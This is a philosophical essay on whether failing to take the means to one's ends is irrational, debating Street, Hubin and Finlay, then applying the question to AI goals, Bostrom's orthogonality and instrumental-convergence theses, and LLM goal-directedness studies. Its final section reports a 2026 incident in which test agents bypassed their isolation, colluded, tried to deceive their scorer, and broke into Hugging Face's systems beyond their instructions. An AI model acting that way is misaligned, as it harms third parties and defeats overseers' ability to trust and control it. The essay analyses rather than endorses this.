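If the means-ends rule has authority because nobody could have reasons without it, a Kantian will ask what else people need in order to have reasons. Sharon Street's Humean constructivism is open to this question. She holds that a person's reasons are whatever follows from what that person already values. Kantian constructivists agree that reasons depend on the standpoint of someone who acts, but they think some reasons follow for anyone who acts. Street denies this, but she accepts the means-ends rule, which she needs to say that people can be mistaken by the standard of their own values.

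A Kantian can present Street with a dilemma. If she rejects the means-end principle, she can't get from what people value to what they have reason to do, and her theory turns into skepticism about reasons. If she accepts it, she has to consider means that serve every end. A person must be alive to play chess, start a family or do anything else, even commit suicide. People also need some freedom to act. So everyone who pursues any end has a reason to secure these things, whatever their ends are. The Kantian calls this reason categorical, and concludes that Street can't dismiss categorical reasons as incoherent.

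Street can accept this conclusion without giving up much. The reason still depends on having some end or other, and a suicidal person has a reason to stay alive only until the act is done. Kantians admit they need a separate argument to show that anyone has a reason to protect other people's lives. Since the instrumental norm lets people give up their ends, it doesn't by itself give them a reason to take even the means that serve every end.

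The more serious problem for Street is the authority of the principle. She regards it as a conceptual truth, part of what it is to value something. But her own objection to Kantians is that such truths don't give anyone reasons. It is a conceptual truth that a parent must have a child, for instance, but this doesn't give anyone a reason to have children. If valuing an end involves responding to the means, then the man with the bad tooth may not value his tooth, in which case he hasn't made an instrumental mistake. Street could reply that conceptual truths about valuing do guide people who are already trying to achieve something. But Kantians say the same about conceptual truths about agency, as Korsgaard does in her recent work on Kant when she derives the principle about means from the nature of willing.

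### Hubin's norm without a ground

Dreier's defense does not answer another objection, that if reasons pass from ends to means, there must first be a reason for the end. The philosophy blog post *hypothetical imperatives* (2010) compares a theory that has only hypothetical imperatives to an irrigation system with no water in it. On this view, "if you desire X, you should do Y" really means that you should do Y supposing that X is a worthy goal. Korsgaard draws the related conclusion that without norms about ends, there can be no requirement to take the means.

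Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that this objection misunderstands the Humean theory. He finds two claims in the theory. One is that someone who has a reason to pursue an end also has a reason to take the means, and hardly anyone disputes it. The other is that reasons ultimately come from an agent's desires or, as he prefers to say, from what the agent values for its own sake. Critics think that the second claim leads to an inconsistent position, which Hubin sets out as follows:

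1. Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
2. Ends can't convey reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
3. Reason can't assess ends in themselves.

Someone who accepts all three has to conclude that practical reason endorses nothing. Hubin rejects the second and defends his position with an analogy from the philosophy of law. Legal positivists hold that law is entirely a human product. A parking regulation may be valid because a statute authorizes it, and the statute valid because the constitution authorizes it, but this chain has to end somewhere. Hans Kelsen thought lawyers must presuppose the validity of the basic norm at the end of the chain. H. L. A. Hart disagreed. He thought a society's most basic legal rule, which determines what counts as valid law there, is neither valid nor invalid, and people simply accept it. He compared asking whether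 this rule is valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris, the test for all other measurements in metres, was itself correct.

Hubin says the same of ultimate ends. They are brute facts about a person's psychology, and an action is rationally advisable for that person if it stands in the right relation to them. The man with the bad tooth values his tooth, and only the dentist can save it, so it is advisable for him to go. He doesn't also need a reason to value the tooth. Hubin can therefore answer the comparison with irrigation. On his view, reasons for means don't flow from reasons for ends, because an action is advisable if it serves an end the person has.

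Hubin acknowledges that this answer lowers the norm's status. He says that people trivially ought to take efficient means to their ends if "ought" refers to rational advisability, but that this is only one perspective from which to give advice. He would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons that their values give them. Similarly, someone can admit that he has a legal reason to do something but think it unimportant. On Hubin's view, the poisoner has a reason to buy poison. Schroeder notes in *Instrumental Mythology* that most theorists find it obvious that merely having an end doesn't give a person a reason to take the necessary means. Hubin can disagree because he uses "reason" in such a weak sense.

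In an earlier paper, Hubin had made the stronger claim that nobody can dismiss a charge of instrumental irrationality by saying that he doesn't care about the ends in question, since they are his own ends. Mason objects that this no longer holds once Hubin bases the charge on brute facts about desires. A person may look at his life from some other perspective, such as that of a virtuous agent, and think that serving his desires matters less. Mason is right, and the example of the tooth shows this without appealing to a rival ideal. The man does care about his tooth, but he can still say that he doesn't care whether he does what serves the things he cares about, and Hubin has no further reply to him.

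Mason also doubts that Hubin has described anyone who breaks the norm. Hubin's example is Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and tries to achieve it by keeping the peace, although only standing up to her mother would work. Hubin uses the case to show that his theory can criticize what people pursue. Mason replies that Amelia has merely made a mistake about causes. Hubin concedes something close to this in a note, saying that Amelia's failure to change doesn't show a lack of practical rationality if she doesn't believe a change would serve her ends better. But his theory allows for the man who knows the means and ignores it, because Hubin holds only that valuing something typically moves people to pursue it.

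Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, separates ends from motivation more sharply. Something is dear to a person if she would be pleased to picture it fully, and she acts rationally if she looks after what is dear to her as best she can. A plumber's children are dear to him even while he is thinking only about a dripping tap. By this test, the man at home may care a great deal about his tooth without being disposed to do anything about it, and he then acts irrationally, so Fehige can easily describe a breach of the norm. But Fehige also says that philosophers can adjust the details of this notion of desire to suit the role they want it to play in their account of rationality. Like Hubin's account, Fehige's sets a standard but leaves open what someone who rejects it has done wrong.

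### Finlay's search for a norm

Finlay thinks that Humeans should stop looking for a justification, because reason issues no such command. He uses two tests. One is the violation condition, that a norm must be one that people could break. The other is that a norm of reason must be reasonable to expect people to follow. Anyone who uses their reason must be able to see that the demand is legitimate, and nobody can have an intelligible objection to it. Finlay starts with the way people ordinarily state the norm and revises it until it passes the test of reasonableness:

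1. If you desire an end and an action is a means to it, you ought to do the action.
2. If you desire an end and believe that an action you can perform is the necessary means to it, you ought to do the action.
3. If you desire an end and believe that an action you can perform is the necessary means to it, you ought to try to do the action or stop desiring the end.
4. If you intend an end and believe that an action you can perform is the necessary means to it, you ought to intend the action or stop intending the end.

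The means-end norm, as ordinarily stated, is too demanding. It requires people to take means that are beyond human powers or that they have never heard of, and to take every means when one would do. If the norm is restricted to necessary means, it still applies to people who have several options. For example, if a man can get to the dentist only by bus, by taxi or on foot, then doing one of the three is a necessary means.

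Even with these restrictions, a norm that requires people to do the action is unreasonable. A man who tries to go to the dentist but trips because his shoelaces are tied together is clumsy but not irrational. The norm must also let people give up the end, or it would require a would-be poisoner to buy his poison. But people can't stop desiring things at will, and often they don't need to. Someone may value world peace and believe that the only way to achieve it is to kill half the world's population. It would be unreasonable to demand that they stop valuing peace.

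Finlay concludes that the norm must concern ends to which a person is committed. He takes this commitment to be an intention, the state that lasts from the decision until the action. A decision is over in a moment, and a person who decides tonight to drive to work tomorrow isn't yet trying to drive anywhere. Finlay accepts that it is reasonable to expect people who intend an end to intend what they believe necessary for it, or else give up the end. He also holds that intending to do something now is already trying to do it, so a man who makes no attempt to leave the house doesn't intend to leave it now.

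But nobody can break the norm about intentions, Finlay argues:

1. To intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about.
2. So anyone who intends an end intends to do whatever is necessary for it.
3. An intention is a disposition for one's deliberation to track a certain goal.
4. While a person believes that a particular action is the necessary means, his efforts to do whatever is necessary will track that action.
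5. So he intends that action.

In the third and fourth steps, Finlay answers an objection. Intentions don't generally transfer from one description of an action to another. In his example, he turns on the light to avoid stepping on a kitten, knowing that this will startle the fish. He intends to turn on the light but not to startle the fish, although he does both by flipping one switch. So a person might intend to do whatever is necessary without intending the particular thing that he believes is necessary. Finlay answers that beliefs about means are special because they pick out the feature of an action that will produce the result. If the switch failed, he would look for another way to light the room, but not for another way to startle the fish.

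If the argument works, the connection between intending an end and intending the means is a law of logic. Finlay thinks this explains why the instrumental norm seems undeniable, since nobody can reasonably object to a demand that nobody can fail to meet. Rationalists, he says, use the phrase "willing an end" vaguely. Some meanings of the phrase make the norm possible to break and others make it reasonable, but none does both.

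The man with the bad tooth therefore doesn't violate any norm. If he only wants to save the tooth, reason doesn't require him to do anything about it. If he claims he intends to save it, knows he has to leave now, and makes no attempt to leave, his claim is false. James Skidmore, who defends the norm, imagines a man who says he intends to spend the weekend at the beach. The man agrees that the bus is the only way to get there and says he won't take it, but he goes on looking forward to the weekend. Skidmore concludes that nobody can make sense of this man as an agent with an end, and that every agent must therefore accept the instrumental principle. Finlay can agree that the man makes no sense but conclude that he doesn't intend to go to the beach.

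### What the smoker does wrong

Philosophers often use smokers who give in to temptation as examples of instrumental irrationality. Finlay points out that someone who has resolved to quit may believe, correctly, that he can smoke today and still quit tomorrow, so he isn't neglecting a necessary means. If he has instead resolved never to smoke again, starting now, Finlay can't imagine him lighting a cigarette while he still has that intention. The smoker may have decided that this cigarette will be the last or given up hope of quitting. He may also be deceiving himself, perhaps by reasoning that his deadline hasn't yet passed in the Pacific time zone. He probably still wishes he could quit, but that is different from intending to.

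Finlay doesn't deny that the smoker deserves criticism. He adapts Hume's remark that people call calm passions "reason", and suggests that people call behavior irrational when a fleeting desire defeats a stable one. Examples are the smoker, who acts on a passing urge against his settled wish to stop, and a footballer who loses his temper and commits a foul that costs his team the match. Calling them irrational means criticizing them from the point of view of their own stable concerns.

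Finlay similarly says that every "ought" is relative to some end. Someone watching a crime documentary may say that the murderer should have used a gun without endorsing the murder or stating a command of reason, because the remark is relative to the murderer's end. In this sense there is an "ought" for every desire, and it has authority over a person only as far as he cares about the end. Finlay also thinks that nobody needs to be told to take a means they already know to be necessary, though people may need information, a reminder or a push.

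This is a good account of the smoker, and of the man who gives up his tooth for an afternoon in his rose garden. It doesn't help with the man in the original example, who has no fleeting desire that could defeat his wish to keep the tooth. Relative to saving the tooth, he ought to see the dentist, but he already knows that. Finlay would probably say that the man's desire is idle. Whether that is right depends on whether someone can really intend an end and still neglect the means.

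### Can someone intend an end and neglect the means?

In a passage that Finlay quotes, Raz says that pursuing the means is only one part of having an end, and that philosophers are wrong to think this makes instrumental irrationality impossible. A person who doesn't pursue the means may still have the end if he feels conflict, guilt or remorse. Finlay replies that people can also feel these things about ends that they merely want or think they ought to have. This shows that guilt doesn't prove that someone has an intention, but guilt may still count alongside other evidence.

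The other evidence could be considerable. Suppose the man with the bad tooth has booked an appointment, turned down a lunch that would clash with it, refused to let another dentist pull the tooth, and told his sister that he will keep the tooth. At nine o'clock he remembers the appointment, knows that he has to leave, and stays in his chair. Nothing tempts him to stay, and he hasn't decided to give up on saving the tooth. Finlay has to say that the man lost his intention at nine o'clock. One could equally say that he still has it but it has failed to move him.

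Finlay's own definition of intention supports the second description. If an intention is a disposition to track a goal, it may sometimes fail to operate, as a fragile glass may survive a fall. In his fourth step, Finlay claims that a person's deliberation *will* track the necessary means, but a disposition doesn't guarantee that. He could reply that this disposition never fails, but he would need an argument for that, and the example of the smoker doesn't provide one. This is the strongest objection to his claim that nobody can break the norm. He can still fall back on the view that a principle could pass both of his tests without being a command of reason, if desires explain our criticism of people just as well.

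Other ways of breaking the norm are less convincing. Finlay admits that people have intentions they aren't thinking about, so the man could forget his appointment. But this looks like a failure of memory, and he isn't knowingly neglecting anything. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, thought it irrational to act against a past resolution that one hasn't consciously canceled. Finlay replies that if he had resolved as a child never to make his children eat vegetables, he would not now be irrational to insist that his daughter eat hers.

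Hubin attacks the violation condition. He imagines taking part in Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks to someone in another room. A participant who refuses to increase the shock because he won't hurt an innocent person is following a norm, even though the shocks were fake and he couldn't have hurt anyone. So a norm can guide someone who can't break it. But this participant believes he could break it, and in other circumstances he could. If Finlay is right, nobody could ever break the norm about intentions. Hubin's own test is that a norm must do more than match what people would do anyway, and a law of logic about intentions fails that test too.

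Finlay's argument also covers only necessary means, a gap he acknowledges in a note. Suppose a man knows two dentists who could save his tooth equally well, and for no reason chooses the one who costs more and hurts more. He intends to save his tooth and is doing something sufficient to save it, so nothing in the argument shows that his choice is impossible, and many people would call it irrational. Finlay says that with more space he would argue that this can't happen either, but he doesn't give the argument.

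Someone who finds Finlay's conclusion too strong can still doubt that there is a special norm about means. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* offers a skeptical account on which other demands of coherence among a person's attitudes explain the cases philosophers usually attribute to instrumental rationality. The man who stays in his chair could then be irrational for the same sort of reason as a man with inconsistent beliefs. This view doesn't help the Humean, however, because a demand for coherence among attitudes, like the instrumental norm, doesn't depend on what the person wants.

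### Which response is closest to Hume?

On the skeptical reading, Hume is closest to Finlay, who presents himself as defending Hume and agrees that there are no commands of pure reason. But Hume reaches this conclusion by arguing that actions and volitions represent nothing and so can't be contrary to reason. Finlay's argument requires intentions to have contents, and it implies that no one can intend an end while neglecting the means. Hume's argument doesn't require that, and his view of causation suggests that such neglect is possible. He could accept that the man in his chair still intends to save his tooth, and deny only that the man is being unreasonable.

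On the instrumentalist reading, Hubin is the follower closest to Hume. In the second *Enquiry*, the man who exercises for his health eventually reaches an end for which he can give no further reason, and Hume doesn't think this undermines the man's earlier reasons. Hubin likewise holds that reasons end in brute facts about what people care about.

Dreier's response fits Hume less well on this reading, since it requires a norm whose authority does not depend on desire, which is the kind of authority Clarke and Wollaston wanted. Hume could still accept the lesson of Carroll's dialogue. He thought that custom, not a further premise, leads people to expect thunder after lightning, and he could say that something in human nature leads them from ends to means in the same way. But that would be a description of human psychology, and Dreier needs a rule that people ought to follow.

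None of the three matches the virtue reading. That reading agrees with Finlay that people who neglect the means to their ends don't offend against reason. Finlay also uses Hume's account of sympathy to explain how we criticize people whose desires we don't share. But on Finlay's account, the critic takes the point of view of the person she criticizes, so she can say that the murderer should have used a gun. Hume's spectator also sympathizes with the victim. He would judge the murderer's character from the general point of view, and would object to the choice of weapon only if it made the victim suffer more.

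## What follows for calling an AI's pursuit of its goals rational or irrational?

The following case is about as close as a machine could come to the man with the bad tooth. Someone asks an AI system to book the last seat on a train. The system correctly writes in its reasoning that it must send the booking request before noon. Nothing blocks the request and the system has no other task, but it fails to send the request by noon.

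The user might call the system ineffective, meaning that systems like this one predictably fail to book trains. This is a causal claim that experience can test. The user might also complain that the system falls short of the standard its makers or users set for it. Or the user might call it irrational because it has an end and knows the necessary means, but neither takes the means nor gives up the end.

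Only the charge of irrationality applies the instrumental norm, so it is the only one of these judgments that the skeptical reading of Hume rules out. If actions can't be contrary to reason, the system hasn't acted irrationally, but it is still bad at booking trains and its user still has grounds for complaint. Those grounds don't depend on the system having ends. A knife that won't cut falls short of what its owner wants from it, even though a knife has no ends.

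These are inferences from a debate about people, and not all of Hume's arguments apply neatly to AI. A system's goal may be a written instruction, which has content of a kind Hume thought passions lack. But an instruction to book a seat can't be true or false, so reason in the strict sense still couldn't find it mistaken. The virtue reading applies less well. In a note to the second *Enquiry*, Hume denies that a useful inanimate object is virtuous, because we feel differently about its usefulness than about a useful person's. A Humean who faults the booking system would probably be applying its users' standard rather than accusing it of a vice.

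### Intelligence and final goals

Writers on the dangers of AI often cite the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, for instance, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

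Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which he calls something like instrumental rationality. Despite that description, a system can be intelligent in this sense without satisfying the instrumental norm, just as the man with the bad tooth may be an excellent planner and still stay at home.

Bostrom deliberately writes of intelligence rather than rationality, because some philosophers mean more by "rationality" than he needs. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares in the usual way about his future pains and pleasures, but is indifferent to any that will come on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that the man need not be unintelligent. Hume went further when he said that preferring one's own lesser good is not contrary to reason. A Kantian could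 think Hume wrong about this and still agree with Bostrom that a very intelligent machine might not care about future Tuesdays.

Bostrom cites Hume for the theory that beliefs alone can't motivate action, not for a norm of instrumental rationality. The theory answers the objection to the orthogonality thesis that a sufficiently intelligent system would acquire beliefs about what is good, which would necessarily motivate it. Bostrom says his thesis can draw support from Hume's theory but doesn't presuppose it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a system might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Engineers might also build a system so unlike us that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

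The thesis therefore doesn't depend on the skeptical reading, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. Someone could hold that reason requires every agent to take the means to its ends, or even to be moral, and still accept the thesis, as long as a clever agent can fail to do what reason requires.

The thesis is also only about what is possible. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that people wrongly treat Bostrom's arguments for this possibility as support for a stronger claim, and so overestimate the chance that AI will be hostile.

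### Predicting what a system will do

Bostrom's prediction about behavior comes from a separate claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things are useful for almost any final goal. A system can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, improves its thinking and technology, and acquires resources. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things, even if they don't value them for their own sake. With the steps filled in, the argument runs:

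1. For a wide range of goals, acquiring resources makes success more likely.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system will recognize this.
3. A system that has a goal and recognizes a means to it tends to take that means, unless the costs or some other goal outweigh it.
4. So many sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to acquire resources.

The first two steps concern causes and the system's knowledge of them. Without the third, we can't infer what the system will do, since it might know exactly how to get more computers and not try to get them. Bostrom writes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize its instrumental reasons "and so act" in ways that serve its goals. By writing "and so", he assumes that recognizing a means generally leads to taking it.

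A requirement of reason to take the means to one's ends couldn't replace this assumption, because agents might not do what reason requires. The prediction doesn't need such a requirement either. A system trained to take effective means will tend to take them whether or not reason requires it to. So neither the skeptical reading nor a successful defense of the instrumental norm is evidence about whether capable systems will seize resources. Hume likewise based his prediction that greed would restrain itself on what people are like.

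Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion about Hume, but he keeps the two kinds of question apart. He focuses on intelligence because it is the most relevant concept for predicting what different systems would do. He warns that when we ask whether their behavior is prudent or moral, we shouldn't overlook the possibility of powerful systems that are neither.

The assumption about behavior doesn't follow from the definition of a rational agent. Much of AI research has used a definition from decision theory, on which a rational agent maximizes expected utility. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. This is a standard for how people should decide. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that people often don't decide this way, so the theory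 is little use for predicting what they will do. It would be useful for predicting a machine's behavior only if the machine came close to satisfying the definition, and that has to be checked for each machine.

Bostrom doesn't expect intelligent systems to become coherent in every respect. An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can lose money to a clever bookmaker, much as the collector with circular preferences lost money to the dealer. But an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker may gain little from correcting its beliefs, and correcting them takes effort.

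### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon accept that the orthogonality thesis is true of one kind of intelligence, but deny that it can support the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. They reconstruct that argument as combining the orthogonality thesis with the premise that AI much more intelligent than humans is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They argue that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

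The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. Müller and Cannon think an important part of this is the ability to change the frame of a problem, or to reconsider what is relevant to it. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a fixed goal. A chess program has a lot of this, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to widen its frame and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could do this wouldn't also ask whether winning matters.

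Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary, improved version of AlphaGo, the Go program. On the usual view, the program can think that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent to lose. But it supposedly can't think that stabbing its opponent would hurt them and should therefore be avoided, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

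A defender of the orthogonality thesis can answer that the system could consider every thought on the list and act only on those that bear on winning. Hume similarly argues that learning that one thing causes another doesn't move people who care about neither. On this view the line isn't arbitrary, because the system's goal determines what is relevant to its conduct.

In reply to suggestions of this sort, Müller and Cannon say that humans do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that general intelligence allows people to revise their goals, but not that it compels every intelligent agent to do so. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible. People also often judge one goal by another, as when the adult gives up winning because she wants the child to be happy. A system with only one final goal would have no other goal to judge it by. Bostrom adds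 that an agent usually has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it.

They also consider two assumptions that might repair the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. They object that someone who warns of a "risk" to humanity would then be expressing only a personal preference. But Bostrom doesn't need this assumption, because he allows that there may be objective moral facts. It doesn't follow from the skeptical reading of Hume either, since that reading leaves people free to judge ends by feeling.

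The other repair is to suppose that a system might see that its goals are wrong but have no motivation to change them. Müller and Cannon grant that this is possible, for Humean or other reasons, but say it would need a defense and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. The last point seems mistaken, because if a system can have moral insight and keep its goals anyway, then even a generally intelligent system could have almost any goal, which is the orthogonality thesis. They also ask whether a superintelligent AI without motivation would be a threat, but a system that lacks moral motivation may still be highly motivated to do something else, such as win at Go.

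Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger against someone who claims that a generally intelligent system would probably never revise its goals. The orthogonality thesis doesn't support that claim. Whether reflection would change a particular system's goals is a causal question, and the answer may differ between systems. In a forum post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, Cannon gives the argument a weaker conclusion, that a superintelligent AI is possible and "might have a goal" at odds with human existence. A claim about what is possible is enough to support that conclusion. Müller and Cannon also accept that very capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

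### Models that did not use what they knew

Two studies from 2025 tested whether language models act on what they can work out. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". A model that does badly because it lacks an ability can still be fully goal-directed if it uses the abilities it has. Their measure is:

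GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Choosing blocks at random would give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the towers it actually builds average 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A score of 1 means it made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

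To find out what each model could achieve by fully using its abilities, the researchers tested them separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks, which were between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. The researchers first recorded how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had estimated heights equally accurately during the tower task.

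The other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes the model only had to name the best division, but in other tasks it had to build the towers while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. In the hardest version it also had to measure the blocks. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, each 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

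Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have fully used theirs on every task. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task, and the longer text it had to process didn't explain the difference. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It then wrote "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor pair of towers.

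Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a larger gap between what a model worked out and what it did. In their problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons that give random rewards. Some buttons give more on average, so the player has to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press the ones that have done well. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound algorithm, scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often. The player presses the button with the highest score.

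The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a medium-sized Google model, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 steps each. In 87% of cases its written calculation identified the right button. But even when the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 64%.)

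When Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of the model by rewarding successful play, these versions tried more of the buttons. In one comparison, adding a reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Without fine-tuning, the 27B model played almost as well as the algorithm if the researchers had it try every button at the start. So the model could use information about the buttons, but often didn't take the steps needed to get it.

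Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these percentages aren't a guide to the systems of late 2026. A more recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that an agent coped well with tasks that involved instrumental goals, but that irrelevant cues that looked like goals influenced what it did. According to the study, an agent may also fail consistently because it lacks an ability, so failure alone doesn't show that it wasn't pursuing the goal.

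### Irrationality, weak motivation or no goal

Schmied and colleagues call their result a "knowing-doing gap", and Everitt and colleagues ask how motivated their models are. Neither group claims that the models broke a requirement of reason. Whether the models did so depends first on what their ends were.

When Gemma2 miscalculated, it was like the man who relies on oil of cloves. When it calculated correctly but pressed another button, it seems more like the man who stays at home. However, pressing the right button was a necessary means only if Gemma2's end was to follow the algorithm, not if its end was to earn as much as possible, because another button might have paid more on that occasion. Similarly, Gemini could have built the best towers by luck after measuring each block once. So a model can waste much of its ability without breaking the instrumental norm.

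The tower study gives some support to weak motivation as an explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the measuring task when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what it could have done. Everitt and colleagues also point out that they measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and these goals could compete with careful measurement. A model that stopped measuring for this reason would be like the man who gives up his tooth for an afternoon among his roses, and need not have broken the instrumental norm.

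Some of the models may not have had the goal at all. A language model can write that more measurements are needed because such sentences are common in careful reasoning, even if they have little effect on what it does next. In one of Schmied and colleagues' tests, the smallest Gemma2 model chose the most frequent action in its record 96% of the time. If it chooses this way even when that action has brought low rewards, there is little reason to say that it wants the reward.

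To show that a model was irrational, someone would have to show that it failed to take a means it believed necessary to an end it still had. The same difficulty arose for the man who books an appointment and stays in his chair. Finlay would presumably take a model's inaction to show that it didn't intend the end. But if an intention can sometimes fail to operate, the rest of the model's behavior may show that it still has the end. Everitt and colleagues ran a test that could provide such evidence. They asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, made it fall down partway through, and recorded how far the models rebuilt it. A model that keeps rebuilding the tower but never measures a block twice gives better evidence of a neglected means than one that gives up when the tower falls.

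Engineers can try to improve a system without first deciding whether its behavior is irrational. Schmied and colleagues changed how their models behaved by changing the rewards, and they could measure the improvement without making that judgment.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents pursued their aims very persistently, but it is hard to say what those aims were. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined some 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the actions of about 1,200 of the agents.

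Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that would prove it had succeeded. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified vulnerability couldn't be used to break in. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and within hours worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything.

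The agents didn't think they could use these flags, because they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by another route. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented this check, and the computed flags would have worked. The agents nevertheless spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they did this mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

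Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. For example, several volunteered to try to take down their own target programs, to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If it didn't, the agent would almost certainly fail, but the others would learn something. Whether this was a sensible thing to do depends on the goal one attributes to the agent:

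| Goal attributed to the agent | Holding back a computed flag | Risking its own target program |
|---|---|---|
| To pass its own test | It missed an effective means because of a false belief | It worked against its goal, unless it thought its test was already lost |
| To solve its task by the permitted method | It did nothing contrary to its goal | It worked against its goal |
| To help the other agents deceive the scorer | It missed an effective means because of a false belief | It took a means to its goal |

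The verdicts in the table are inferences, since METR reports the agents' beliefs and apparent motives but doesn't judge whether the agents were rational. An agent that wanted to pass and held back its flag was ineffective, but even an instrumentalist wouldn't call it irrational, because it didn't believe submitting the flag would work.

The experiments are harder to assess because the evidence fits more than one account of the agents' goals. METR found that agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". But the agents who recruited volunteers sometimes also appealed to self-interest. One told another that it had "NO scoring value loss" to fear from an experiment, because it had already seen its computed flag. An agent that accepted this could take the risk even if it cared only about its own score. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents had learned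 in training to collaborate with other agents. They may have treated the requests they received as instructions, in which case an agent that wrecked its own run was doing what it took to be its task.

METR relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts, and it warns that these readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Its account of the agents' motives is therefore less secure than its account of what they did. But judging the attack by OpenAI's standard doesn't require knowing the motives. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified vulnerability, and the attack on Hugging Face broke those instructions whatever goal the agents had.
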